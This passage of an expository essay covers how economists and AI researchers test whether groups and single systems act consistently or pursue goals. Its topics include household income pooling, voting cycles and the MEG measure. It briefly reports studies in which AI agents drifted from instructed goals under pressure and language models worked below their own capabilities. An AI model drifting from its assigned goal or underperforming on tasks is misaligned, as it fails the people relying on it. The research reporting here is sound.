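Ordinary shoppers make mistakes, so economists also measure how inconsistent a set of choices is. The most common measure is Afriat's efficiency index. It ignores a comparison unless the basket the buyer passed over was cheaper by some margin, and it finds the smallest margin that removes every contradiction. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) explains that setting the index at 0.95 is like supposing that the consumer threw away 5% of their budget. Maya and Joe score 0.8, because each month they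 passed over a basket that cost 80% of what they spent. A perfectly consistent buyer scores 1. The index depends on the worst contradiction, so one unusual shopping trip can lower the score of an otherwise consistent buyer. The Houtman–Maks index instead counts how many choices one would have to discard to make the rest consistent.

### Three voters with sensible rankings

A group's choices can also form a cycle when all its members take part in every decision. Suppose the library committee has a grant to spend on books, computers or longer opening hours. Ada ranks them in that order. Ben puts computers first, then hours, then books. Carla puts hours first, then books, then computers.

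Books beat computers by two votes to one, because Ada and Carla prefer them. Computers beat longer hours with the votes of Ada and Ben, but longer hours beat books with the votes of Ben and Carla. We could write down a utility function for each member but not for the committee, because each option would need a higher number than the one it beats, which is impossible when the votes form a cycle. As in the discursive dilemma, the group is inconsistent even though each member is consistent.

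The committee's decision then depends on the order of voting. If the chair puts books against computers first, and then the winner against longer hours, longer hours win. If the chair starts with computers against longer hours, and then puts the winner against books, books win. An observer inferring the committee's goal from its final decision would mostly be learning about the chair's choice of order.

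Majority rule doesn't always produce inconsistent choices. If Carla shared Ada's ranking, the two of them would win every vote and the committee would look like a consistent chooser.

### Couples as a test case

Economists have tested households more thoroughly than any other kind of group. For a long time they used the *unitary model*, which treats a family as one decision-maker with one utility function. They justified it by assuming that the family reaches a consensus or that one member's preferences prevail. The model makes two predictions that economists can test with spending surveys.

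The first test is *income pooling*. If a household maximises a single utility function, its purchases should depend on its total income and not on who receives it. Moving £20 a week from the husband's income to the wife's should not change what the household buys.

The second prediction concerns how purchases respond to prices. Write xᵢ for the amount of good i that the household buys, pⱼ for the price of good j, and m for total spending. The household's compensated response is

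Sᵢⱼ = ∂xᵢ/∂pⱼ + xⱼ ∂xᵢ/∂m.

The first term is the change in purchases of good i when the price of good j rises. The second adds back the effect of the household's lost spending power. The unitary model predicts *symmetry*, or Sᵢⱼ = Sⱼᵢ for every pair of goods. If a higher coffee price leads a compensated household to buy more tea, a higher tea price must lead it to buy more coffee at the same rate. This is because a single utility function implies a single lowest cost of reaching any given level of satisfaction. Sᵢⱼ measures how the effect of one price on that cost changes as the other price changes, and the order of the two prices doesn't matter.

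Pierre-André Chiappori proposed a more general *collective model* in 1988. Each member has their own preferences, and the only assumption about how they settle their differences is that the result is *Pareto-efficient*, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. For a couple, this amounts to maximising

μ·u₁ + (1 − μ)·u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are the partners' utility functions and μ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the first partner's wishes. If μ never changed, the sum would itself be a utility function, and the couple would pass every test of the unitary model. But μ may depend on prices, wages or who receives a benefit. If dearer childcare weakens one partner's bargaining position, the couple's spending on shoes may change for reasons that have little to do with the cost of shoes.

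*Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* (Browning and Chiappori, 1998) derives how such a couple's purchases must respond to prices. The response Sᵢⱼ is a symmetric part plus a product aᵢbⱼ, where aᵢ is how much purchases of good i depend on the weight μ, and bⱼ is how much a compensated change in the price of good j shifts μ. Sᵢⱼ can therefore differ from Sⱼᵢ, but only through this product, because price changes disturb the symmetry only by shifting μ.

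The test used surveys of household spending in Canada. Symmetry was rejected for couples but not for people living alone. Income pooling was also rejected for couples, but none of the collective model's restrictions were. This doesn't establish that couples are efficient, because a weak test can fail to reject a false hypothesis. The contrast with single people is more informative, because a bad formula for demand or careless record-keeping should have caused symmetry to fail for them too.

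### From the wallet to the purse

To test income pooling, researchers need income to move between partners for reasons unrelated to the couple's tastes. In most data it doesn't, since a wife who earns more than other wives may also want different things. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, used a British reform of the late 1970s, which transferred a substantial child allowance to wives, as a natural experiment. They looked at clothing because it is usually clear who will wear it. In the Family Expenditure Survey, spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to spending on men's at the time of the reform, which should not have happened under the unitary model.

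The reform reached every family with children at once, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the shift in spending. Hotchkiss (2005), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, repeated the comparison and found that relative spending on women's clothing had also risen among childless couples, who never received the allowance. Fashion or relative prices might therefore explain part of the original result. Ward-Batts (2008) looked at more goods and supported the original conclusion. Spending on toys, pocket money and takeaway meals rose, spending on cigars, pipe tobacco and snuff fell, and couples without children showed no similar shifts. Fathers losing some control over the money is a more plausible explanation for this pattern than a change in tastes that occurred only in families with children.

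A later reform allowed a better comparison. Until 2003, Britain usually paid its tax credit for low-income working families through the main earner's wages. The replacement paid the part meant for children to whichever partner looked after them. *British Tax Credit Simplification, the Intra-household Distribution of Income and Family Consumption* (Fisher, 2014) compared low-income couples with middle-income couples, who were less likely to be affected. The sums were large for these low-income families, with an average award before the reform of about £81 a week, when the main earner in a recipient couple made about £201.

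Fisher found no effect on broad categories of spending but did find changes within them. Spending on toys, games and musical instruments rose, and spending on gambling fell. Families also spent more on the home and less on holidays, so it is unclear how much the children gained overall. The effects were modest, but any effect counts against income pooling, since the reform did little to change how much families received. The results also count against some theorists' prediction that, as societies became more equal, it would no longer matter which partner received a benefit.

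Outside Britain, Beznoska (2023), in *Testing the Income Pooling Hypothesis*, also broadly rejected perfect pooling among German couples. But a person who receives money doesn't always control it. *Women's Power in the Household*, Seema Jayachandran and Alessandra Voena's review of research in low- and middle-income countries, found mixed results from transfers targeted at women.

Researchers have since studied whether couples stick to a bargain over time. Under *full commitment*, partners agree when they marry on a plan for dividing everything they will ever have, whatever happens to their wages. According to *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply* (2026), studies have rejected full commitment using data on consumption and inheritances in the United States, and on consumption, time use and pensions in Japan. The paper also notes that tests typically reject the unitary model's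 main predictions. If couples renegotiate when their circumstances change, a household might waste nothing in any given year and still have no single goal that lasts for decades.

### What a pass is worth

A group can pass the test of consistency even if it picks at random. Suppose Maya and Joe's income doubles while prices stay the same. They can still afford every basket they could before, and any basket that uses up their new budget was previously too expensive. Whichever of these new baskets they buy, the purchase can't contradict their earlier choices. A contradiction is possible only when budgets cross, so that each includes baskets that the other does not.

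Even then the test may be weak. The March and April budgets cross, but a shopper who spent the £10 by picking a random point along each month's budget line would still pass 89% of the time. The choices contradict each other only if the March choice falls in the third of its line that April's budget also covers and the April choice falls in the corresponding third of its own line, which happens one time in nine. A pass by a real household on those two budgets would therefore be little evidence that it chooses consistently. A claim that a group is consistent needs a baseline, such as how often random choices on the same budgets would pass.

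The collective model is easier still to satisfy. Maya and Joe's purchases violate GARP but are compatible with the collective model, which takes at least three goods and three budgets to test. Hubner used three years of Dutch data on clothing, food and recreation. Of 605 couples, 598 met the conditions checked for the collective model, while 380 of 463 single people satisfied GARP. The couples faced a looser test, so their higher pass rate doesn't show that they are more rational than single people. The 83 single people who failed were presumably one agent each, so a failure doesn't prove that several agents are at work. It can also happen because tastes change or people misreport what they spend.

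Experimenters can choose budgets that cross. In *Collective consumption models with restricted bargaining weights*, Bruyneel, Cherchye and De Rock (2011) gave pairs of people a joint budget for wine, orange juice and M&Ms, required them to agree on how to spend it, and tested their choices against the collective model. *Collective Rationality*, an experiment registered for late 2025, was designed to measure Afriat's index for people choosing alone and then for the same people in groups of three or five, a comparison that most household surveys lack.

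A perfect score also doesn't show whose preferences the group is following. If Maya decides everything, μ is fixed at 1, and the household is exactly as consistent as she is. If the couple always give equal weight to both partners, μ is fixed at one half, and they will also satisfy GARP. Only in the second case might the household have a goal of its own, because it maximises a compromise that neither partner would choose alone. We can't tell the two cases apart from the household's purchases unless we know what each partner wants.

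One way to find out is to study people who live alone, assuming that preferences don't change when someone finds a partner. Hubner tested this assumption by replacing both members of a couple, on paper, with a single man and a single woman, and checking whether the couple's purchases could still be explained as a bargain between two people with those tastes. If preferences are stable, some mixture of the matches that pass this check should reproduce the choices observed among couples and single people. No mixture came close enough in the Dutch data. The Russian evidence is weaker, since only two of ten combinations of years led to a rejection of stable preferences at the usual 5% level. Still, it would be risky to use the purchases of people who live alone to infer whose wishes a couple is following.

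Watching who makes the decisions may not help either, because a member who makes every choice may not be the only one whose wishes count. In *Delegation in the family*, Baland, Boltz and colleagues (2026) argue that a spouse may stay out of a decision because they expect to like the outcome anyway and have better things to do. The spouse left in charge can even end up worse off than the one who delegated.

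### A committee with vetoes

Many arguments for modelling an agent with a utility function appeal to the risk of exploitation. An outsider could drain the library committee's grant by offering a series of swaps, each for a small fee. The majority would pay to exchange books for longer hours, then hours for computers, then computers for books, and the committee would have paid three fees to return to its original choice. This suggests that any group that can't be exploited must be maximising something.

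John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disputed that inference in the essay "Why Subagents?" (2019). Suppose every member of the committee has a veto. Ada blocks the exchange of books for longer hours, Carla blocks hours for computers, and Ben blocks computers for books, so the outsider gets nothing. No series of swaps can bring the committee back to its starting point with less money, because every member must accept each swap.

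Yet the committee has no single utility function. It keeps books if it starts with books and computers if it starts with computers. An indifferent chooser would give up computers for books plus £5, but the committee would not, because Ben would still refuse. Its preferences are *incomplete*, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good. Wentworth held that any system that has incomplete preferences and cannot be exploited could be viewed as such a committee of utility-maximising members. A group's starting position therefore matters for measurement. An observer who ignored it would see the committee keep books on one occasion and computers on another, and might attribute the difference to confusion.

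In a later essay, *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth recalls that he began by asking what the utility function of the world's financial markets was. The essay objects to his original argument on the grounds that members with vetoes have a reason to bargain them away. Suppose Ada and Ben run a two-person committee and expect one of two proposals next year, each equally likely. One is worth 10 to Ada and −1 to Ben, and the other is worth −1 to Ada and 10 to Ben. With vetoes, either proposal would fail and each member would get nothing. If they agree now to accept whichever comes, each can expect a gain of ½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = 4.5, so both should sign. A contract that covered every possible proposal in this way would require the committee to accept whenever the total gain exceeded the total loss, and the committee would then be maximising a single utility function.

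The objection is strongest where contracts are easy to make and everyone knows what the others want. In practice, members may exaggerate how much a proposal would hurt them. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under broad conditions, a buyer and a seller who each keep their own valuation private can't be sure of completing every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Contracts also have to hold when members' circumstances change. Married couples are unusually well placed to make long-term bargains, but the American and Japanese studies that rejected full commitment suggest that even they don't bind themselves completely.

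## Measuring goal-directedness in a single system

A household whose purchases pass every test of revealed preference behaves as if it had some utility function. The tests don't measure how much that function helps predict what the household will do next, compared with knowing its habits. Researchers have built measures of this predictive benefit for single systems, mostly simulated mice, moving dots and language models. They could try the same measures on a committee or a firm by treating it as a single system with inputs and outputs.

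### Returning after a disturbance

The oldest test is based on feedback and requires no probabilities. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" that a machine has a purpose if feedback from its target corrects its course. In this sense, a torpedo that homes in on a ship has a purpose, but a clock does not, whatever its maker intended, because its hands don't move towards any particular final position.

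The philosopher Ernest Nagel later described two marks of a goal-directed system. It is *persistent* if it corrects for disturbances, and *plastic* if it can reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes. The biologist Daniel McShea uses the same two marks and treats them as matters of degree. A bacterium swimming up a trail of sugar shows both, as does the furniture firm that kept growing against its owner's wishes.

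However, a marble in a bowl also shows both, because it rolls back to the bottom from wherever one pushes it. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring the disturbance and the correction to be physically independent. The marble fails this requirement because the push that displaces it also determines the force that brings it back. Sweating meets it because a body could in principle grow hot without sweating. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* takes a related approach and proposes interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have a goal from those with a mechanism that stores and stabilises one.

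The test also works poorly for goals that a system never reaches. If a cat crouches all afternoon at a mousehole with no mouse in it, there is no final state for it to return to. We would still say the cat is trying to catch a mouse, because we can predict what it would do if one came out.

Researchers still test persistence much as they used to. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents a goal in their instructions and then pressured them to pursue competing objectives. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that such models process) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree.

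### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned Dennett's intentional stance into a comparison between two kinds of description. A *device* description lists the system's response to each input, while an *agent* description gives a goal from which the system's behaviour can be derived. For a program that plays Go well, "it tries to win" is far shorter than a list of its millions of internal settings. For a falling stone, "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the curve of its path, but Newton's laws do.

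To make the comparison, an observer starts with a large collection of possible devices and another of possible agents, and gives each member some weight. Let M_d be the probability that the devices, averaged by weight, assign to the behaviour the observer saw, and let M_g be the same for the agents. If the observer at first thinks the two kinds equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

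Averaging matters because the devices as a group could produce almost any behaviour, so their average gives each behaviour only a small probability. A short list of goals can give the observed behaviour a higher probability if the system pursues one of them.

Orseau and colleagues compared agent and device descriptions of a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, the triangle's next move depended on the kind of square in front of it and its last move. In the agent descriptions, it headed for one of the balloons by a shortest route, with some chance of error at each step. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent descriptions made its path about 940 times more probable than the device descriptions did. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device descriptions made its path hundreds of millions of times more probable. Neither kind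 fit random movement well, and the comparison gave a 92% probability that the triangle was a device.

One path headed for a balloon and then turned towards another. A model of an agent with a single fixed goal explained this path worse than a model of a device did, but a model of an agent that occasionally changed goals explained it much better than either. Allowing for such changes is useful for studying organisations, because their aims change. However, an observer who allowed them too freely could fit a goal to any path.

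The result depends on which goals the observer thinks to include. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, but "avoid walls" was not among the four goals, so the agent explanation had little chance of fitting better. Kenton and colleagues raise two further problems. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already too short for naming a goal to shorten it. And the method uses only what a system actually does, so something that is optimal by accident, like the rock that happens to fit a pipe, may count as an agent.

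### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt if its actions had different effects. They turn this definition into an experimental procedure for finding which parts of a causal model are decisions and which are the goals behind them.

If the mouse on the icy floor changes its policy when the experimenter moves the cheese or alters the ice, it may be making a decision. To check, the experimenter removes every effect of the mouse's choice, for example by putting the mouse on a belt that moves the same way whichever direction it walks. A mouse that was choosing its direction to get the cheese should then stop adjusting that choice to where the cheese is. If it kept adjusting, its behaviour would have some other cause, such as a reflex.

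A second intervention separates ends from means. The experimenter delivers the cheese by chute, regardless of where the mouse stands, and then varies the ice again. If the mouse no longer responds to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. This test would be valuable for collectives because it could distinguish a firm that wants growth for its own sake from one that wants growth to repay a loan.

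The test classifies many AI systems the same way as the thermostat. A program that learns by trial and error and then stops learning is not an agent, but the training process that produced it is, because training in a changed world would have produced a different program. Similarly, a heater shop's pricing program is an agent if it keeps learning from sales. If its makers stopped its learning before they sold it, only the larger system that includes the makers is an agent.

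Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right decisions and goals if the agents respond optimally to every change, and if the experimenter can alter each part of the system's surroundings and let the agents know. Few real collectives come close to meeting these conditions. The procedure also gives only a yes-or-no answer, which doesn't suit a system that pursues a goal inconsistently, such as a mouse that goes for the cheese on most days.

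### Scoring a mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a numerical measure of goal-directedness to replace a yes-or-no judgment. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a given goal than by guessing at random.

In their example, the cheese is on the left or right with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The proposed utility function U gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

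The observer first needs to know what the goal predicts. A perfect cheese-seeker would never miss, but MacDermott and colleagues also want to recognise clumsy ones. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, they therefore take the most random policy that achieves it. Anything less random would smuggle in a further assumption, such as a liking for the left. Entropy measures randomness, so the task is to choose probabilities q(d) for the options d that maximise

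−Σ q(d) ln q(d),

while keeping the average utility at the required level and making the probabilities add up to 1. Using a multiplier β for the first constraint and λ for the second, and setting the derivative for each option to zero, gives

−ln q(d) − 1 + βU(d) + λ = 0,

so q(d) is proportional to e^(βU(d)). The number β describes how reliably the system pursues the goal. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best option.

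The predicted probability that the mouse goes towards the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)). The observer chooses the β that best predicts the mouse, which is the one that makes this probability equal to the mouse's actual rate of 0.8. This requires e^(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2.

The observer then scores the prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the mouse's actual choice, which is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess scores ln ½ = −0.69. The difference, 0.19 *nats* (the unit of information for natural logarithms), is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always chose the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, or exactly one bit.

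In general, for a policy π and a utility function U,

MEG = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( ln q_β(D) − ln(1/n_D) ) ],

where the sum runs over the system's decisions D, n_D is the number of options at each, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does.

| Mouse | MEG towards cheese, in nats |
|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Goes away from the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 |
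| Always turns right | 0 |
| Moves at random | 0 |

The mouse that always turns right is perfectly predictable, but knowing about cheese is no help in predicting it, so it scores zero.

### How the score behaves

Doubling every number in a utility function shouldn't change how strongly a system pursues it, since the numbers only express an order and relative distances. MEG stays the same, because the observer can halve β and make the same predictions. An older method fixes β at 1, so its score depends on the scale of the utilities. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that its predictions of the perfect mouse would score −0.13 with the original utilities and −0.018 with doubled ones, although the mouse behaves the same way in both cases.

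A system also scores zero for any goal it can't affect. If the cheese is in another building, every policy gets the same utility, so the only policy we can predict from the goal is the most random one. For the same reason, a trader in Leeds who wants rain in Peru scores zero for that goal.

It is less intuitive that a mouse that avoids cheese gets the same score as one that seeks it. The best β for the avoiding mouse is −ln 2, which predicts its behaviour as well as ln 2 predicts the seeking mouse's. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident. They suggest adding a minus sign to distinguish avoidance from pursuit. Anyone studying a collective should add it, to distinguish a firm that reliably loses money from one that reliably makes it.

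The score also grows with the number of decisions and options. A perfect mouse scores 6.9 nats over ten independent choices like the one above, and a choice among four directions can score up to 1.39 nats instead of 0.69. This makes sense if the score measures evidence against random behaviour. But a platform that ranks millions of posts a day will have a very large total even if its ranking follows a goal only slightly, so comparisons between systems should at least use the score per decision.

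A policy scores lower for goal-directedness when its goal is easier to reach. MacDermott and colleagues computed the best policy on a small grid with a cliff, and then enlarged the region that counted as success. The policy scored 37.8 with one goal square and 18.9 with four. When they instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policy kept heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted it better than the one they had specified. Similarly, a firm's survival from one year to the next is weak evidence that it aims to survive if most firms with its advantages would have survived anyway.

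This search for a goal must consider only outcomes, such as the mouse's position, and leave out the actions themselves, because any system that never acts at random is perfectly goal-directed towards doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a decision affects a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, the intermediate outcome scores at least as high as the distant one. Someone who measured only MEG could therefore mistake a means for an end. Kenton and colleagues' second cut is designed to prevent this mistake.

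Finally, the score describes behaviour only in the circumstances where it was measured. If the cheese had always been on the right, the mouse that always turns right would score a perfect 0.69 for cheese, then fall to zero once the experimenter varied the side. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG under interventions may solve this. Their method already needs more than records of past behaviour, because it requires running different policies in the system's surroundings, which is easy with a simulated mouse but very hard with a stock exchange.

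### A committee that scores higher without a new goal

Suppose the three members of the library committee must choose between two book suppliers, one of which would serve readers better. All three want the better supplier. Each identifies it with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and they decide by majority.

The committee chooses correctly if all three members are right or exactly two are:

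0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

With two options, a choice that is right with probability p scores ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Each member alone scores 0.08 nats and the committee scores 0.17. An eleven-member committee of the same kind would be right 92% of the time and score 0.42.

The committee's score is about twice a member's, although the members' goals and effort haven't changed. The committee is more capable because counting votes cancels some of the members' errors. Someone devoted to a goal can also score low. If the suppliers were so alike that a devoted librarian could pick the better one only 55% of the time, the librarian would score 0.005, hardly more than someone choosing by coin toss.

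The committee's higher MEG score is correct. "It wants the better supplier" predicts the committee's choices more accurately than it predicts Ada's, and in that sense the committee is more goal-directed than she is. But the higher score is not evidence that a goal arose at the level of the group, and an observer who treated it as evidence would find emergent goals wherever people pool their judgment.

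### Separating effort from ability

Everitt and colleagues try to remove ability from the measure by comparing a system with what it could have done. Their formula is

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance given its capabilities − random performance).

A system that fully uses its capabilities scores 1 even if it performs badly, and one that performs no better than chance scores 0. A score above 1 means the investigator has underestimated the system's capabilities.

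Ada, who is right 70% of the time and can do no better, scores (0.7 − 0.5) / (0.7 − 0.5) = 1. The committee also scores 1 if we count the ability to pool three votes among its capabilities. Now suppose the members are less attentive when they know that others will vote too, so that each is right only 60% of the time. The majority is then right with probability 0.648, and the committee's score falls to 0.148 / 0.284 = 0.52. If we had used the best member as the standard of capability, the original committee would have scored 0.284 / 0.2 = 1.42, which is above 1 because that standard omits the ability to pool votes.

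The hard part is finding out what a system could have done. Everitt and colleagues gave language models tasks that divide into smaller ones. In one, the model had to choose two blocks and stack them into the tallest possible tower, after taking as many noisy measurements of the blocks as it liked. As a smaller task, they first asked the model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 builders that made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The simulated towers showed what the model could have achieved if it had measured as carefully in the full task as in the smaller one.

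The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 on four main tasks involving three to five blocks. Most of the models performed below the level their own abilities allowed. They did worst at gathering information, because every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score.

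Models that performed better were not always more goal-directed. No model carried out the building plans perfectly when the environment sometimes changed the model's moves at random, but the same two models scored very highly on goal-directedness because they built as well in the full task as in the simple one. GPT-4o scored lower because it was nearly perfect at building to order but no better than the rest at the full task. The models ranked in roughly the same order across all four tasks, and also when Everitt and colleagues knocked down the models' towers to see whether they would rebuild them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little.

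Long conversations can degrade a model's work, which might have explained the shortfall. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the small tasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better that way than on the undivided task, so length did not fully explain the shortfall.

A low score can still have several explanations. The score measures only pursuit of the goal in the instructions, and developers often train models to be brief, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing brevity instead. The method also requires tasks where performance on the parts predicts performance on the whole, and it assumes that small tasks demand less motivation than large ones. Both conditions are hard to meet in organisations. Departments might perform well in separate tests but badly together because nobody has arranged for them to share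 information, and an outsider could easily mistake this for indifference to the common goal.

### Looking for mistaken beliefs

A system can also fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. Arghal and colleagues looked for this by examining a model's behavior and internal states. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, to move through grids to a goal square. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time.

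The model took the optimal step 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids, seven squares across, and 78.7% of the time on the largest, fifteen across. Walls reduced accuracy more, from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as drifting to the right.

When Arghal and colleagues placed a useless key in a grid with no door, the model picked it up in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal steps led towards it. The researchers suspect the model had learned from descriptions of games that keys are worth having. An observer who saw only those steps might have inferred a goal that nobody had given the model.

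To find out how the model represented its surroundings, Arghal and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small program that reads information from a model's internal activity. The probe reconstructed a blurred map and identified about 70% of its squares correctly. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong steps would have been right if this map had been accurate. In these cases, the model may have been heading for where its internal map placed the goal.

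That figure probably overstates how many mistakes came from false beliefs. The model can move in only four directions, and on an open grid two of them are often equally good, so an inaccurate map will justify some wrong steps by chance. The model's steps also agreed with the reconstructed map less often than with the real grid. Finding information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once.

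One can look for a company's beliefs more directly in its stock lists and forecasts, and check whether a bad purchase order resulted from an error in a stock list.

### Many goals for the same behaviour

No amount of observation can identify a unique utility function. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the familiar example of total indifference, a utility function that values all outcomes equally and so fits any behaviour. MEG rules out this example because total indifference predicts random behaviour and therefore scores zero.

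Other explanations can still fit the same behaviour. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want it, or it may hate cheese and systematically choose the wrong direction. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to decide between such accounts when a system may be irrational. MEG cannot distinguish them either, because it allows β to be negative as well as positive.

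The two accounts make the same predictions about the mouse as it is, so someone who only wants to predict it could say the choice between them doesn't matter. But if the mouse got better at choosing, it would eat more cheese on one account and less on the other. Experiments help more than philosophy in deciding between such accounts. In principle, an investigator who can design a system's surroundings can identify its goal, but Arghal and colleagues note that this requires strong assumptions, including optimal behaviour, which language models are unlikely to satisfy. Firms and committees seem no more likely to satisfy them.

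For a collective, it is often enough to rule out the rival goals that would lead to different decisions. "High prices" and "high profits" may explain the heater shops' behavior equally well while demand is strong. If demand collapses, prices should stay up under the first goal and fall under the second, and a competition authority would want to know which to expect.

### Whether the measure is objective

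Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind is objective. In their view, it captures how well a formal model fits a system, and a different model would give a different answer.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples concern goals that make no difference to behaviour. If a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese, random wandering and determined searching are equally unsuccessful. Every mouse then gets a MEG score of zero, and they object that this makes all the mice equally goal-directed, because zero is also the highest score available. But MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as evidence, and a grid without cheese provides none, though an experimenter could get some by adding cheese.

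In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the mouse's measured goal-directedness depends on whether the diagram shows its moves affecting where it ends up. It shouldn't, because the definition gives zero whenever every policy has the same expected utility, however one draws the diagram.

Their point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger. It might also settle for cream cheese, or for cheese tomorrow. An experimenter can test each alternative, but there is always another. With a collective, the problem appears as soon as one writes down a goal. "Engagement" on a platform might mean comments, hours of use or advertising revenue, and each would give a different score.

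Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system will reveal its goals. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two tasks, then asked another program to work out from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. The experiment is a weak test of that conclusion, because the networks only sorted points into two classes and didn't pursue goals. But it does show that very different internal arrangements can do the same job, so a company's organisation chart may not reveal its goal.

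They grant that the measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. A practical investigator would find little to dispute in that. They themselves prefer to simulate many interacting agents and watch for features such as persistence, which would be a more elaborate version of the 1943 test.

### Choosing a frame

Abel and colleagues make the broader claim that agency depends on a *reference frame*. They take agency to require a boundary between the system and its surroundings, actions that originate in the system, a goal, and behaviour that adapts to inputs. They argue that whether a system meets each requirement depends on a prior choice, and these four choices make up the reference frame. A person's stick can count as part of the person or part of their surroundings. A thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees may be broken, or may have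 20 degrees as its goal. A fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself has to change.

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective, not of the system. They prefer to sort systems into three classes by how they handle information. Systems in the lowest class only react, those in the second have a memory but follow fixed rules, and those in the third change their own rules in response to what has happened. A system must be in the third class to be an agent, but not every system in that class is one.

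Their classes still require a frame. They put classical on/off thermostats in the lowest class and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in the second. Presumably the difference is whether the description includes the thermostat's memory of its previous state. The class also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. A frozen pricing program belongs to a lower class than the same program together with the staff who retrain it every month.

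A measurement can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A passenger walking along a moving train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and anyone can check both. The analogy is imperfect because physics has rules for converting between the two speeds, and nobody has such rules for agency. Abel and colleagues leave a precise definition of frames to later work, but they suggest that one might choose between frames by how well they predict or explain. By that standard, an investigator can draw the boundary of Facebook around the ranking formula alone and then around the company as well, report a score for each, and show which boundary better predicts the next change in the ranking.

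### Two mice

All these measures are easiest to apply when the rest of the world doesn't react to the system. Rajcic and Søgaard put a second mouse in the grid to compete for the same cheese. If the first mouse walks away from the cheese, the second has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the first may have anticipated this. Each mouse's best policy therefore depends on the other's. Methods from game theory can find policies that are best responses to each other, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

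If one mouse's habits are settled, an observer can treat it as part of the other mouse's environment and score the other mouse as before. This rarely works for the heater shops, because each learning program's environment consists largely of other learning programs, which may change as they learn. If the observer treats all the shops as one system, their reactions to one another become internal to it. The observer must then define what counts as a decision by the whole system, as distinct from the actions of each shop.

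## When several agents can be modelled as one

An observer who wants to treat the heater shops as one agent needs descriptions of the separate shops and of the supposed whole, and a way to translate between them. In late 2024 Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems made up of humans and AIs, called for a mathematical theory of such nested agents. He calls the subject *hierarchical agency*, because many agents consist of other agents, as a state consists of bureaucracies and citizens. He had already discussed it that May in an interview, Filan's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024).

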